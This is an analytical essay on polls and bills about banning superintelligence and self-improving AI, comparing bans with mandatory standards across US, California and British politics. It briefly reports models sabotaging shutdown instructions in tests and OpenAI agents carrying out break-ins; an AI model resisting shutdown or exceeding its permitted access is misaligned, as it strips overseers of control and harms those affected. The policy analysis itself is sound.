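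Other polls also suggest that party makes only a modest difference. In Britain in 2023, 69% of people who had voted to leave the European Union and 60% of those who had voted to remain supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, according to ControlAI. In the United States, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports worry about AI in both parties. Bryson Gillette found that Republicans made up 47% of those who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible, but only 16% of adults held that view.

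A bigger problem is that the proposal combines several policies. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and the proposal would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. A voter who badly wants a regulator and thinks superintelligence is science fiction would say yes, because the ban wouldn't matter to them. Another voter who wants superintelligence banned for good may say no, because they work for a company that sells AI services and fear the pause. The 68% would then include only the first voter, even though only the second wants the ban.

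Bundling can therefore raise or lower the figure. The British results suggest that it raised it, since regulators and safety rules were more popular there than a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Data for Progress could have tested this by randomly assigning some respondents to judge only the ban, some only the pause and the rest the whole package.

A later American poll focused more narrowly on superintelligence. At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the Data for Progress figure, but the questions were too different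 to show whether support for a ban fell during September. Voters can also oppose companies building superintelligence without wanting a law against it.

### Polls from campaigners

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for the policies they tested. A sponsor can influence a poll without dishonesty, by choosing which proposals to test, what background to give and which results to put in the headline. ControlAI published its 2025 results alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute released its survey with the Statement on Superintelligence.

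The institute also overstated one of its findings. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, then its president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The survey had found that 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but the other 95% included people who weren't sure and roughly one in ten who were content to leave its development to normal business. The 64% figure would have been a fairer headline.

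Groups with other aims, such as the AI Policy Institute, also publish polls that suit them. The institute's results and the campaigners' can both be accurate, because a voter can support a ban in one poll and choose standards over a ban in another.

Polls by organisations with no ban to promote confirm that the public is cautious about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Support was close to the 87% in Britain who backed ControlAI's safety regime, even though Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development. Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024) reports that only 21% of UK adults thought it was a good idea to try to create superintelligence. The centre is part of the Information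 Technology and Innovation Foundation, which opposes bans, so it had no reason to make the public look hostile to AI.

Neutral pollsters can't rule out wording effects either. Fox News warns readers of its own polls that question wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error. A second pollster using different wording can at least check whether a finding holds up. Support for safety standards has held up in such a check, but nobody seems to have done one for a ban on self-improvement.

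### Can polls on superintelligence stand in for polls on self-improvement?

Campaigners who want to ban self-improving AI often have to rely on figures about superintelligence. This is partly justified, because support for the two bans differed by only three points in the ControlAI poll, and the Future of Life Institute's definition of superhuman AI included self-improvement. Campaigners could reasonably guess that around 60% of people would support a ban on self-improving AI if offered no alternative.

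The two bans have similar support, but not necessarily from the same people. With 63% for one and 60% for the other, the overlap could be anywhere from 23% to 60% of adults. It is probably near the top of that range, since people worried about one danger tend to worry about related ones. ControlAI could show the actual overlap by publishing how supporters of each ban answered the question about the other.

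The Future of Life Institute's survey also can't show how much respondents objected to self-improvement alone, because the system it defined both outperforms humans at almost everything and can design better AI.

The two bans would also affect voters differently. A ban on superintelligence would forbid something no company sells, so voters can support it without giving up a product they use. A ban on self-improving AI would change how labs work now and could delay better versions of tools that voters rely on. People may still support the second ban, as they support safety standards that slow development.

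A better question would describe the activity and a drawback of banning it: "AI companies now use AI systems to do much of the work of building their next AI systems. Would you support or oppose a law against this, even if new AI products arrived more slowly?" Pollsters could tell half the sample that human researchers approve each major step, and tell the other half that they don't. If support stayed above 60% in both halves, campaigners could cite this result instead of polls on superintelligence. If support were much lower among those told that humans approve each step, many supporters would mainly want human oversight, which graduated limits could also provide.

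## Support for a ban when regulation is offered as an alternative

At least 37% of the adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported both heavy regulation of advanced AI and an immediate pause. Asking people to choose between two proposals can show which one they prefer. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and mandatory standards, and only about a fifth chose the ban. None of the institute's questions mentioned AI that improves AI, so its survey is only indirect evidence about support for a ban on self-improving AI.

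The institute interviewed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, using opt-in panels from Cint Exchange. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points. The standard formula gives 3.1 points for a sample of that size, so the institute's figure apparently allows for the precision lost through weighting. The survey is about as precise as a random sample of 540 people.

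That margin doesn't cover any bias in who joins a panel. The institute commissioned YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and reports that the results were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so both pollsters could miss the same kinds of people.

### The three pairings

Voters compared three approaches, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

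- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and all "responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models".
- **Ban.** Building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be "illegal for the time being". Companies could build them only after further research had proved them safe.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Developers would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their strongest models. These models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including people using AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control".

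The institute also calls the guardrails "mandatory standards". The results were:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The second approach, which the institute's report calls an "outright ban", is conditional because it ends when research shows that more powerful systems would be safe. It limits how powerful a system may be, but not how much of the work AI does.

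Standards beat the ban by 45 points, with a margin of error of about seven points, so sampling error can't explain the result. The three results are also consistent, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Standards won 78% in one comparison and 66% in the other, which adds up to 144%, so at least 44% of voters must have chosen standards both times.

Bans divided the parties more than standards did. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the AI Policy Institute reports as the widest in its study. Given a choice between standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards, a gap of five points. When standards were the alternative to a ban, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

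### How many people left the ban

The toplines mark questions that only some respondents answered, and these three are unmarked. If the same people answered all three, simple arithmetic gives the minimum number who switched away from the ban when the alternative improved.

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was standards. At most 21% can have chosen the ban both times, so at least 42% chose it over no regulation but not over standards. That is at least two-thirds of those who chose it over no regulation.

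Some of the 42 may have ended up unsure, but at least 29 of the 63 must have switched from the ban to standards, because only 34 of the 100 voters did not choose standards in the last pairing.

These people were being consistent. Someone who thinks standards are best, a ban is second best and no regulation is worst would answer this way. They would probably also say yes to a pollster who asked only whether they supported a ban, and campaigners would count them as supporters.

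A poll by the research firm Verasight suggests that many people who answer a stand-alone question do have something like an unregulated industry in mind as the alternative. In July and August 2025, 67% of the 1,509 US adults polled supported a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks and 16% opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. These figures are close to the AI Policy Institute's, where 63% of voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The comparison is loose because the polls were almost a year apart and covered different systems. Verasight's pause would also last only "until stronger regulations are in place", which gave people who mainly wanted regulation a good reason to support it.

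### Why 82% accepted a condition but only 21% chose the ban

Earlier in the list of questions, 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. This also looks like a conditional ban, and support was about the same among Republicans (83%) and Democrats (84%). At least 48% of voters must have agreed with this statement and then chosen standards over the institute's ban.

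Those answers can be consistent, because the two proposals would take effect at different levels of AI ability. Suppose a company wants to build a chatbot that is slightly better than anything available now but well short of human ability in many areas. The ban would make building it illegal, while the statement wouldn't affect it. A voter who uses AI at work and wants next year's version therefore has a reason to reject the ban but not the statement.

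The statement and the ban also set different conditions for going ahead. The statement requires the company to demonstrate control, which a voter might picture as passing a test in front of inspectors. The ban requires research proving that more powerful systems would be safe, which sounds slower and may be impossible. The statement also covers only what companies "should not" do, without mentioning a law that would make it illegal.

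Above all, a voter could agree with the statement and see standards as the way to enforce it. The standards option required guardrails that keep AI from evading human control. A law that achieved this would satisfy nearly everything in the statement without a ban.

Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised the figure, because this statement was presented without an alternative and was one of three that all favoured caution. The other two, on a guaranteed off switch and on congressional action against loss of control, got 86% and 84%. Giving inattentive respondents less weight would have removed some of this effect, but probably not all.

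So the 82% is good evidence that people want control to come before power. Similarly, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a national poll in which eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. But people who share that aim can disagree about whether a ban is the right way to reach it, so supporters of bans and of standards can both fairly quote the figure.

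### The same test on data centres

The AI Policy Institute ran a parallel test on local data centres. Each version described the ban in the same words, saying that new data centres "would not be allowed to be built in your community". When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the alternative. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on their AI systems, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the alternative.

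The crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that all 1,007 people answered both questions, so different samples can't explain the 19-point fall in support for the ban. The fall was similar across groups. Support fell from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans. It fell by 22 points among both voters under 35 and those aged 65 and over, although the older group was much more opposed to data centres to begin with.

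This is the closest the survey comes to an experiment comparing a ban with a more technical rule, but the institute didn't randomly assign people to one alternative or the other. Someone who has just refused an unregulated data centre may take a second question about one with guardrails as an invitation to compromise. If each person had seen only one of the two questions, the gap might have been larger or smaller than 19 points.

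However, other polls seem to show a similar pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a local data centre in a June and July poll that offered no alternative.

| Proposal | Support when asked alone | Support against no rules | Support against safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban on more powerful AI | 67% (Verasight) | 63% (AI Policy Institute) | 21% (AI Policy Institute) |
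| Ban on local data centres | 61% opposed to one nearby (Annenberg) | 57% (AI Policy Institute) | 38% (AI Policy Institute) |

In both rows, support for a ban is almost as high when the alternative is no rules as when the question offers no alternative, and much lower when the alternative is safeguards. When safeguards were offered, the data-centre ban kept up to two-thirds of its supporters, compared with at most one-third for the AI ban.

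The likely reason is what the safeguards covered. The data-centre guardrails could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. They didn't mention electricity bills, water or noise, so they offered nothing to a person who objects to the building itself. The guardrails in the AI question, by contrast, offered protection against the dangers that would lead most people to want a ban. If this is right, a ban loses the most support when the alternative is regulation that promises the same result.

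AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates support for a regulated data centre. It describes that option as having majority support, but the figure was 47%, and its nine-point lead has a margin of error of almost eight points. The release also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans (76% in the toplines) would accept a data centre with guardrails, but both options in that forced-choice question allowed the data centre. When voters could refuse one, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose the regulated data centre, and another 44% of Democrats chose the ban.

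The 66% who chose standards over a ban on AI may include voters who want no regulation at all, since they would presumably see standards as the lesser evil. Because 8% had preferred no regulation to standards, up to eight of the 66 percentage points could come from people who like neither option.

### Is support for a ban mostly a refusal of no regulation?

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This interpretation is supported by the fact that at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban did so only when the alternative was no regulation.

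The rest of the survey rules out the competing explanation that people simply prefer the milder of two approaches. Voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They chose the stricter approach in every such pairing except the two in which the stricter option was a ban and the milder one came with safeguards.

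AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that battleground voters also wanted AI guardrails in earlier polling. It relies partly on a February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Ohio, Georgia and Michigan.

However, the June question was arguably tilted toward standards. The standards option named two frightening outcomes, bioweapons and runaway AI, and described a law under which models would have guardrails to prevent them. The ban option covered only which new products would become illegal and when companies could resume, without naming any danger that a ban would avert.

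Nobody knows how to guarantee the second of those protections. According to the institute's own report, researchers have treated reliable shutdown as an open problem since before the current generation of systems, and leading models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. Voters who believed the description were right to choose standards, because if guardrails could reliably keep AI under control, a ban would be pointless and its condition would soon be met anyway.

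The description also covers two very different laws. Suppose a lab finishes a new model, and its tests can't rule out that the model would evade human control. If the law requires guardrails that work, the lab couldn't legally proceed, so the standards would amount to a conditional ban for this model. If the law requires only that the lab install and document the best guardrails available, the lab could do that in a few weeks and release the model. The 66% presumably includes supporters of both laws, and those who had the first in mind want something nearly as strict as the ban they turned down.

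Earlier questions may also have raised support for standards. If voters answered in the order of the toplines, they had already considered several forms of safety review before they reached the ban, and one of those questions compared AI models with new drugs. By then, review may have seemed the normal way to handle a dangerous product. The institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three pairings contain no argument for or against any option. They don't mention the cost of complying with standards or the benefits lost through a ban.

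Hearing arguments on both sides might not have changed people's views much. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties then supported five proposals for regulating AI, as well as an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. So voters don't reject bans as such, at least when the target is a weapon. The survey didn't make anyone choose between banning such weapons and regulating them, so it doesn't show which they prefer.

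To erase the 45-point gap, a fairer question would have to move about 23 of every 100 voters from standards to the ban, which is more than a third of those who chose standards. In the June survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the institute described it. If the same 19 points moved from standards to the ban, standards would still lead by 47% to 40%. This is only a rough guide, because the questions behind the 19-point range differed in more than wording. Still, it suggests that most voters do prefer standards to a ban of this kind, but that the three-to-one margin is partly due to how the institute described them.

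The two explanations also have different consequences for campaigners. If people mainly want to avoid an unregulated industry, a ban will lose support as soon as legislators offer credible standards. If people mainly believe that standards would guarantee control, campaigners could win some of them back by explaining that nobody can offer that guarantee. That message would be more complicated than "ban it", since voters would have to understand why standards might fail.

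### Slowing AI and stopping it

Similarly, a CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026 found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The poll came out two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents, whereas the AI Policy Institute conducted its interviews about six weeks before the disclosure. Even this real loss of control doesn't seem to have persuaded most people that development should end.

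CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances from AI, which may be one reason people want some development to continue. People can fear what AI may do and still hope it will help cure a disease, and slowing down seems to offer some protection without giving up that hope. It is also the middle option, which attracts people who haven't thought much about the subject.

Other polls show broad support for caution but don't distinguish people who want to slow AI development from people who want to stop it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. The 64% would presumably include both people who want all development to end and people who want a few more months of testing before each release. Questions that pair caution with speed have the same limitation. Balara (2025), in *Voters say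 go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. In August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Neither poll reported a ban among the options, so anyone who wanted one would probably have chosen the more cautious answer.

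The distinction between slowing and stopping matters for self-improving AI because a ban on it could count as either. The AI Policy Institute's ban would have stopped all progress beyond today's most powerful systems until research proved it safe. A ban on self-improvement would let human researchers continue, and under Ban RSI's version they could keep using today's AI. A voter who told CBS News that AI should slow down could support a ban on self-improvement without contradiction.

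A flat ban would be harder to present this way, because labs would lose their AI coding tools and could fairly tell voters that the next products would arrive much later. Its supporters would have to persuade the public to accept that sharp slowdown. The Ban RSI version would instead require supporters to explain why AI would still be allowed to help build AI.

### The missing choice on self-improvement

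A forced-choice question about self-improvement itself would ask voters whether to ban it or regulate it. One option could be a law that forbids companies from using AI to do most of the research for their next AI system. The other could allow this if human researchers approve every major step and the company obtains a licence. The second option describes a procedure without promising that it will work, which avoids the main fault in the AI Policy Institute's wording.

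The ban would probably get more than 21% in such a contest, because it would leave companies free to release better products and wouldn't have to compete with a description of guardrails that keep AI under control. Voters uneasy about machines building machines might also see human approval as a formality, especially if they learned how many changes an AI lab's agents can make overnight.

Regulation would still have an advantage, because it would keep people in charge without forbidding the work. ControlAI's British poll is weak evidence for this. Licensing had more support than a ban on self-improvement, but respondents judged the two separately, so those who supported both might choose either one if forced.

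Campaigners can partly influence which choice voters think they face. As long as Congress has passed neither a ban nor binding standards, they can truthfully present a ban as the alternative to an industry that largely regulates itself. Respondents given that choice in June favoured a ban by 63% to 17%. A legislator who introduces a bill for mandatory standards gives voters a third option, and companies that want to avoid a ban have a reason to support that bill.

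## From public opinion to votes in legislatures

The campaigners' third claim is that public support for a ban will lead legislators to vote for it. Legislators often fail to pass popular proposals. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) used national surveys to estimate public opinion in each US state on 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, health care and education, and compared the estimates with state law. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

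They also found that states respond strongly to opinion, meaning that a state is more likely to have a policy if more of its people want it. Both findings can be true. For example, states might adopt a policy 20% of the time when 40% of people support it, 40% of the time when 60% do, and 70% of the time when 80% do. More support would then make adoption more likely, but a policy with 60% support would still fail more often than it passed.

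Majorities get their way no more often in Washington. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002. Changes that a narrow majority favoured happened about 30% of the time, and changes with 80% support happened about 43% of the time. Bans on advanced AI often get 60% to 70% support when pollsters offer no alternative, so a ban with the average chance for that level of support would probably fail. These averages cover very different issues, though, and some popular proposals have much better chances than others.

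### Why popular proposals stall

Low salience is one reason a popular ban may not win legislators' votes. In June, 63% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a ban to no regulation, and 17% preferred no regulation. Suppose a House district has 300,000 voters with the same views. Assume, for illustration, that 1% of the ban's supporters would change their vote over the issue, and that 5% of its opponents would, perhaps because they work for AI companies. A member who backed the ban would gain 1,890 votes and lose 2,550, even though the ban is almost four times as popular as the alternative. Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues.

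According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The poll doesn't show how many would switch their vote over AI, because respondents rated goals for AI policy without having to rank AI against rent or health care, as voters do when they choose a candidate.

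The same poll gives legislators little reason to think their party will gain from the issue. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Although 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it, the Democrats had no clear lead. The 64% who said AI was developing too fast included about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. A Republican member who wants to slow AI down therefore can't count on a large majority of the party's voters.

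The issue may be becoming more salient. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want Democrats running for president in 2028 to make a ban on superintelligence a priority. Possible candidates have started to publish plans for AI, but not necessarily for bans. In September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

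Organised opponents can punish a legislator even when most voters aren't following the issue. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to the Wall Street Journal. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. That law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so sponsors of graduated limits, like sponsors of bans, have to expect hostile spending. The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A legislator who voted for safety standards could reasonably hope for some of that money. It would be riskier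 to expect it after voting for a ban on self-improving AI, which would prohibit work Anthropic does every day.

### Who decides what gets a vote

A ban also has to be scheduled for a vote. In Congress, committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing, and party leaders decide which ones reach the floor. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A member who wants to be seen doing something about AI therefore has many bills to choose from, and a leader who dislikes bans can give the time to another bill.

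The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows how little cross-party support can achieve on its own. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and recommend a form of federal oversight, but it isn't a ban. In March 2026 it gained a second Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee of the committee responsible for the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that this might be enough to get the bill considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

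Some advocates want to change who controls the agenda in Congress. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. This could make one body responsible for the issue, but its members could as easily produce a monitoring program as a ban. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

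Even a bill that gets a vote usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then the president's signature. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race with China. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the UN in September he promised to keep the American lead and attacked attempts to control AI as a "globalist scheme". Trump also prefers "superintelligence" as a name for the technology, on the grounds that "artificial" suggests something fake. If that usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound to many people like a ban on AI.

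The objection about China is weaker among the public. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China on AI was highly important, far fewer than thought human control was. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did, and a ban that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

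Sanders answers that the United States and China could make an agreement, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for a deal on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This objection applies much more strongly to bans than to monitoring or emergency powers. A lab that has to stop automating research might fall far behind a Chinese competitor, whereas reporting how much of its research is automated slows it very little.

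### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed two prominent bans in 2026 and three lighter measures that also responded to fears of losing control of AI.

| Bill | Main purpose | Lead sponsors | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September, introduced in the Senate as S. 5493 |
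| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist | Khanna (Democrat) | Planned, with a summary released on 28 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Measure how much AI research AI systems do | Whitesides (Democrat), Harrigan (Republican) | Introduced in the House in August |
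| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publish standards for the safe use of AI agents | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced in the House in September |

None of them has become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti gives the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

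Every lighter bill has a Republican sponsor and neither ban does, but the bans themselves may not be the reason, because the two groups of bills also differ in other ways. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Sanders is the best-known left-wing politician in the country. Their bill would also create a cabinet department and allow long prison sentences, while Khanna's would create a licensing agency. Many Republicans would not support a new department even without a ban.

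The lighter bills would also require much less. The standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find and shut down dangerous agents in their networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), but Common Dreams points out that they would be voluntary. The Monitoring Act would direct a federal centre to track self-improvement and to test whether new models can do AI research on their own. Only the Kill Switch Act would impose a serious duty on developers. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause a catastrophe.

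A Democrat who wants a Republican partner will usually write a bill that a Republican can accept. Bipartisan sponsorship is therefore partly a result of a bill's mildness and can't be treated as a separate advantage of the three lighter bills.

There is some evidence that the ban itself puts off potential supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backed the Kill Switch Act. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but he didn't endorse their ban and said in a public statement that "a more measured approach is necessary". Since he praised the sponsors, he probably objected to the policy, though the bill contained more than a ban. Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, said when introducing it that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce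 Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), which suggests that he doesn't support a pause.

However, some Republicans outside Congress have moved close to Sanders on AI. He and Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference in September, and both oppose data centres. In the Data for Progress poll, most Republican voters supported the Sanders–Casar package. Republican politicians may be withholding support because of Sanders's name or because Trump is hostile, so a different sponsor or president could change their minds.

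The bills are too few and too different to tell these explanations apart. Bans are probably harder to pass, because of the China objection and because groups that support other safety laws are reluctant to support bans. How much harder is unclear, because nobody has seen a conservative Republican introduce a one-page ban. A poll could give a rough answer by describing the same ban to everyone and randomly attributing it to Sanders, to Hawley or to nobody.

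Campaigners can also support both kinds of bill. ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act, and its American director, Connor Leahy, called it "a great step in the right direction" while saying that the risk of extinction needed more work. The danger for ban campaigners is that Congress will pass a kill switch and consider the problem solved. But members who have voted for emergency shutdown powers have accepted that a company can lose control of its AI, which makes them easier to persuade next time.

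### Casar's "skinny bill"

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. The day before, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason reports that Casar proposed a "skinny bill" (a short bill on a single point) against RSI as a priority for the new Congress in an interview released by the podcast *Machine Gods* on 11 November, and said that it might even attract Republicans.

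This applies the campaigners' claim about simplicity to Congress. Without the department and the broader pause, Republicans who dislike large government would have fewer reasons to vote no, and supporters could explain the bill in a sentence. Casar's version would still be conditional, since he wanted the ban to last until "we have better control" of the situation. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Act never defines recursive self-improvement.

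A 2025 bill on the Jeffrey Epstein files is a precedent for getting a short bill around party leaders. Khanna and the Republican Thomas Massie wanted the Justice Department to release the files, but House leaders resisted. The two used a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it. Four Republicans signed along with the Democrats, and the House then passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. The demand was easy to understand, and members would have had trouble explaining a vote against it.

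A ban on RSI would also be easy to explain, but the Epstein files had become one of the biggest stories in the country, no industry was lobbying to keep them closed, and members did not have to worry that releasing them would help China. Casar's idea therefore depends more on public attention than on the length of the bill. Another scandal like OpenAI's July break-ins could draw that attention for a few weeks, and a one-page bill would be much easier to bring to a vote in that time than a plan for a new department.

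No Republican in Congress seems to have publicly backed the skinny bill. Harrigan's stated reason for co-leading the Monitoring Act was that "we need to understand" AI's role in building AI "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". A member with that view could consider a ban premature until the measurements were available, but would have a stronger reason to support one if the measurements showed that AI was doing almost all of a lab's research.

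Cutting the bill down could also lose votes. Voters like regulators more than bans, and a Democrat who mainly wants a federal safety agency has less reason to fight for a bill without one. Someone would still have to decide when control had improved enough for the ban to end. If the skinny bill left that decision to the president, a president who opposed the ban could end it immediately. If the bill left the decision to Congress, the ban would last until both chambers passed another law, which would probably put off members who only wanted a pause.

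### California and Britain

California may soon offer a fairer comparison between a moratorium and graduated limits than Washington does. On 7 December 2026 legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI from Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, also a Democrat, presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which uses graduated limits, on the same day.

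Becker's bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report monthly on how they use computing power. If AI began to advance so fast that it threatened security or the developers' control of their systems, the state's emergency services office could limit research, delay the use of new models inside a company, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. The bill could lead to something like a ban on self-improvement, but only after officials had decided that the pace was dangerous.

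The sponsors belong to the same party and the same chamber, so a difference in how far the bills get would be better evidence about bans than the record of Congress. The comparison would still be imperfect. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports Becker's bill and appeared with him at its launch, a month after suing OpenAI over its loss of control of its models. If Becker's bill passes and McNerney's doesn't, Bonta's support could be part of the reason. Legislators might also merge the two bills. Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any bill that passes.

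Lax and Phillips found that states with more professional legislatures, where members are better paid and have more staff, were more likely to follow majority opinion. California has one of the most professional legislatures in the country, and campaigners there can reach the main labs' employees and their neighbours. But Congress could override a Californian ban. A bipartisan House framework from June would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), though whether a Californian ban survived would depend on the final text. Companies that expect a strict state law would have one more reason to support the federal framework.

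Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence. It was still a proposal on 8 September, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on it and the American bill. Public support is similar in the two countries, but a British government with a majority can pass almost any bill it wants, with no president to veto it and no need for 60% of either chamber. But the government also controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and bills from individual members usually run out of time. British campaigners therefore mainly have to persuade ministers. If they succeeded, a ban could become law far faster than in the United States.

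### Data centres on the ballot

No American electorate has voted on a ban on self-improving AI. The closest votes so far were those on local data centres on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states to restrict their construction, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

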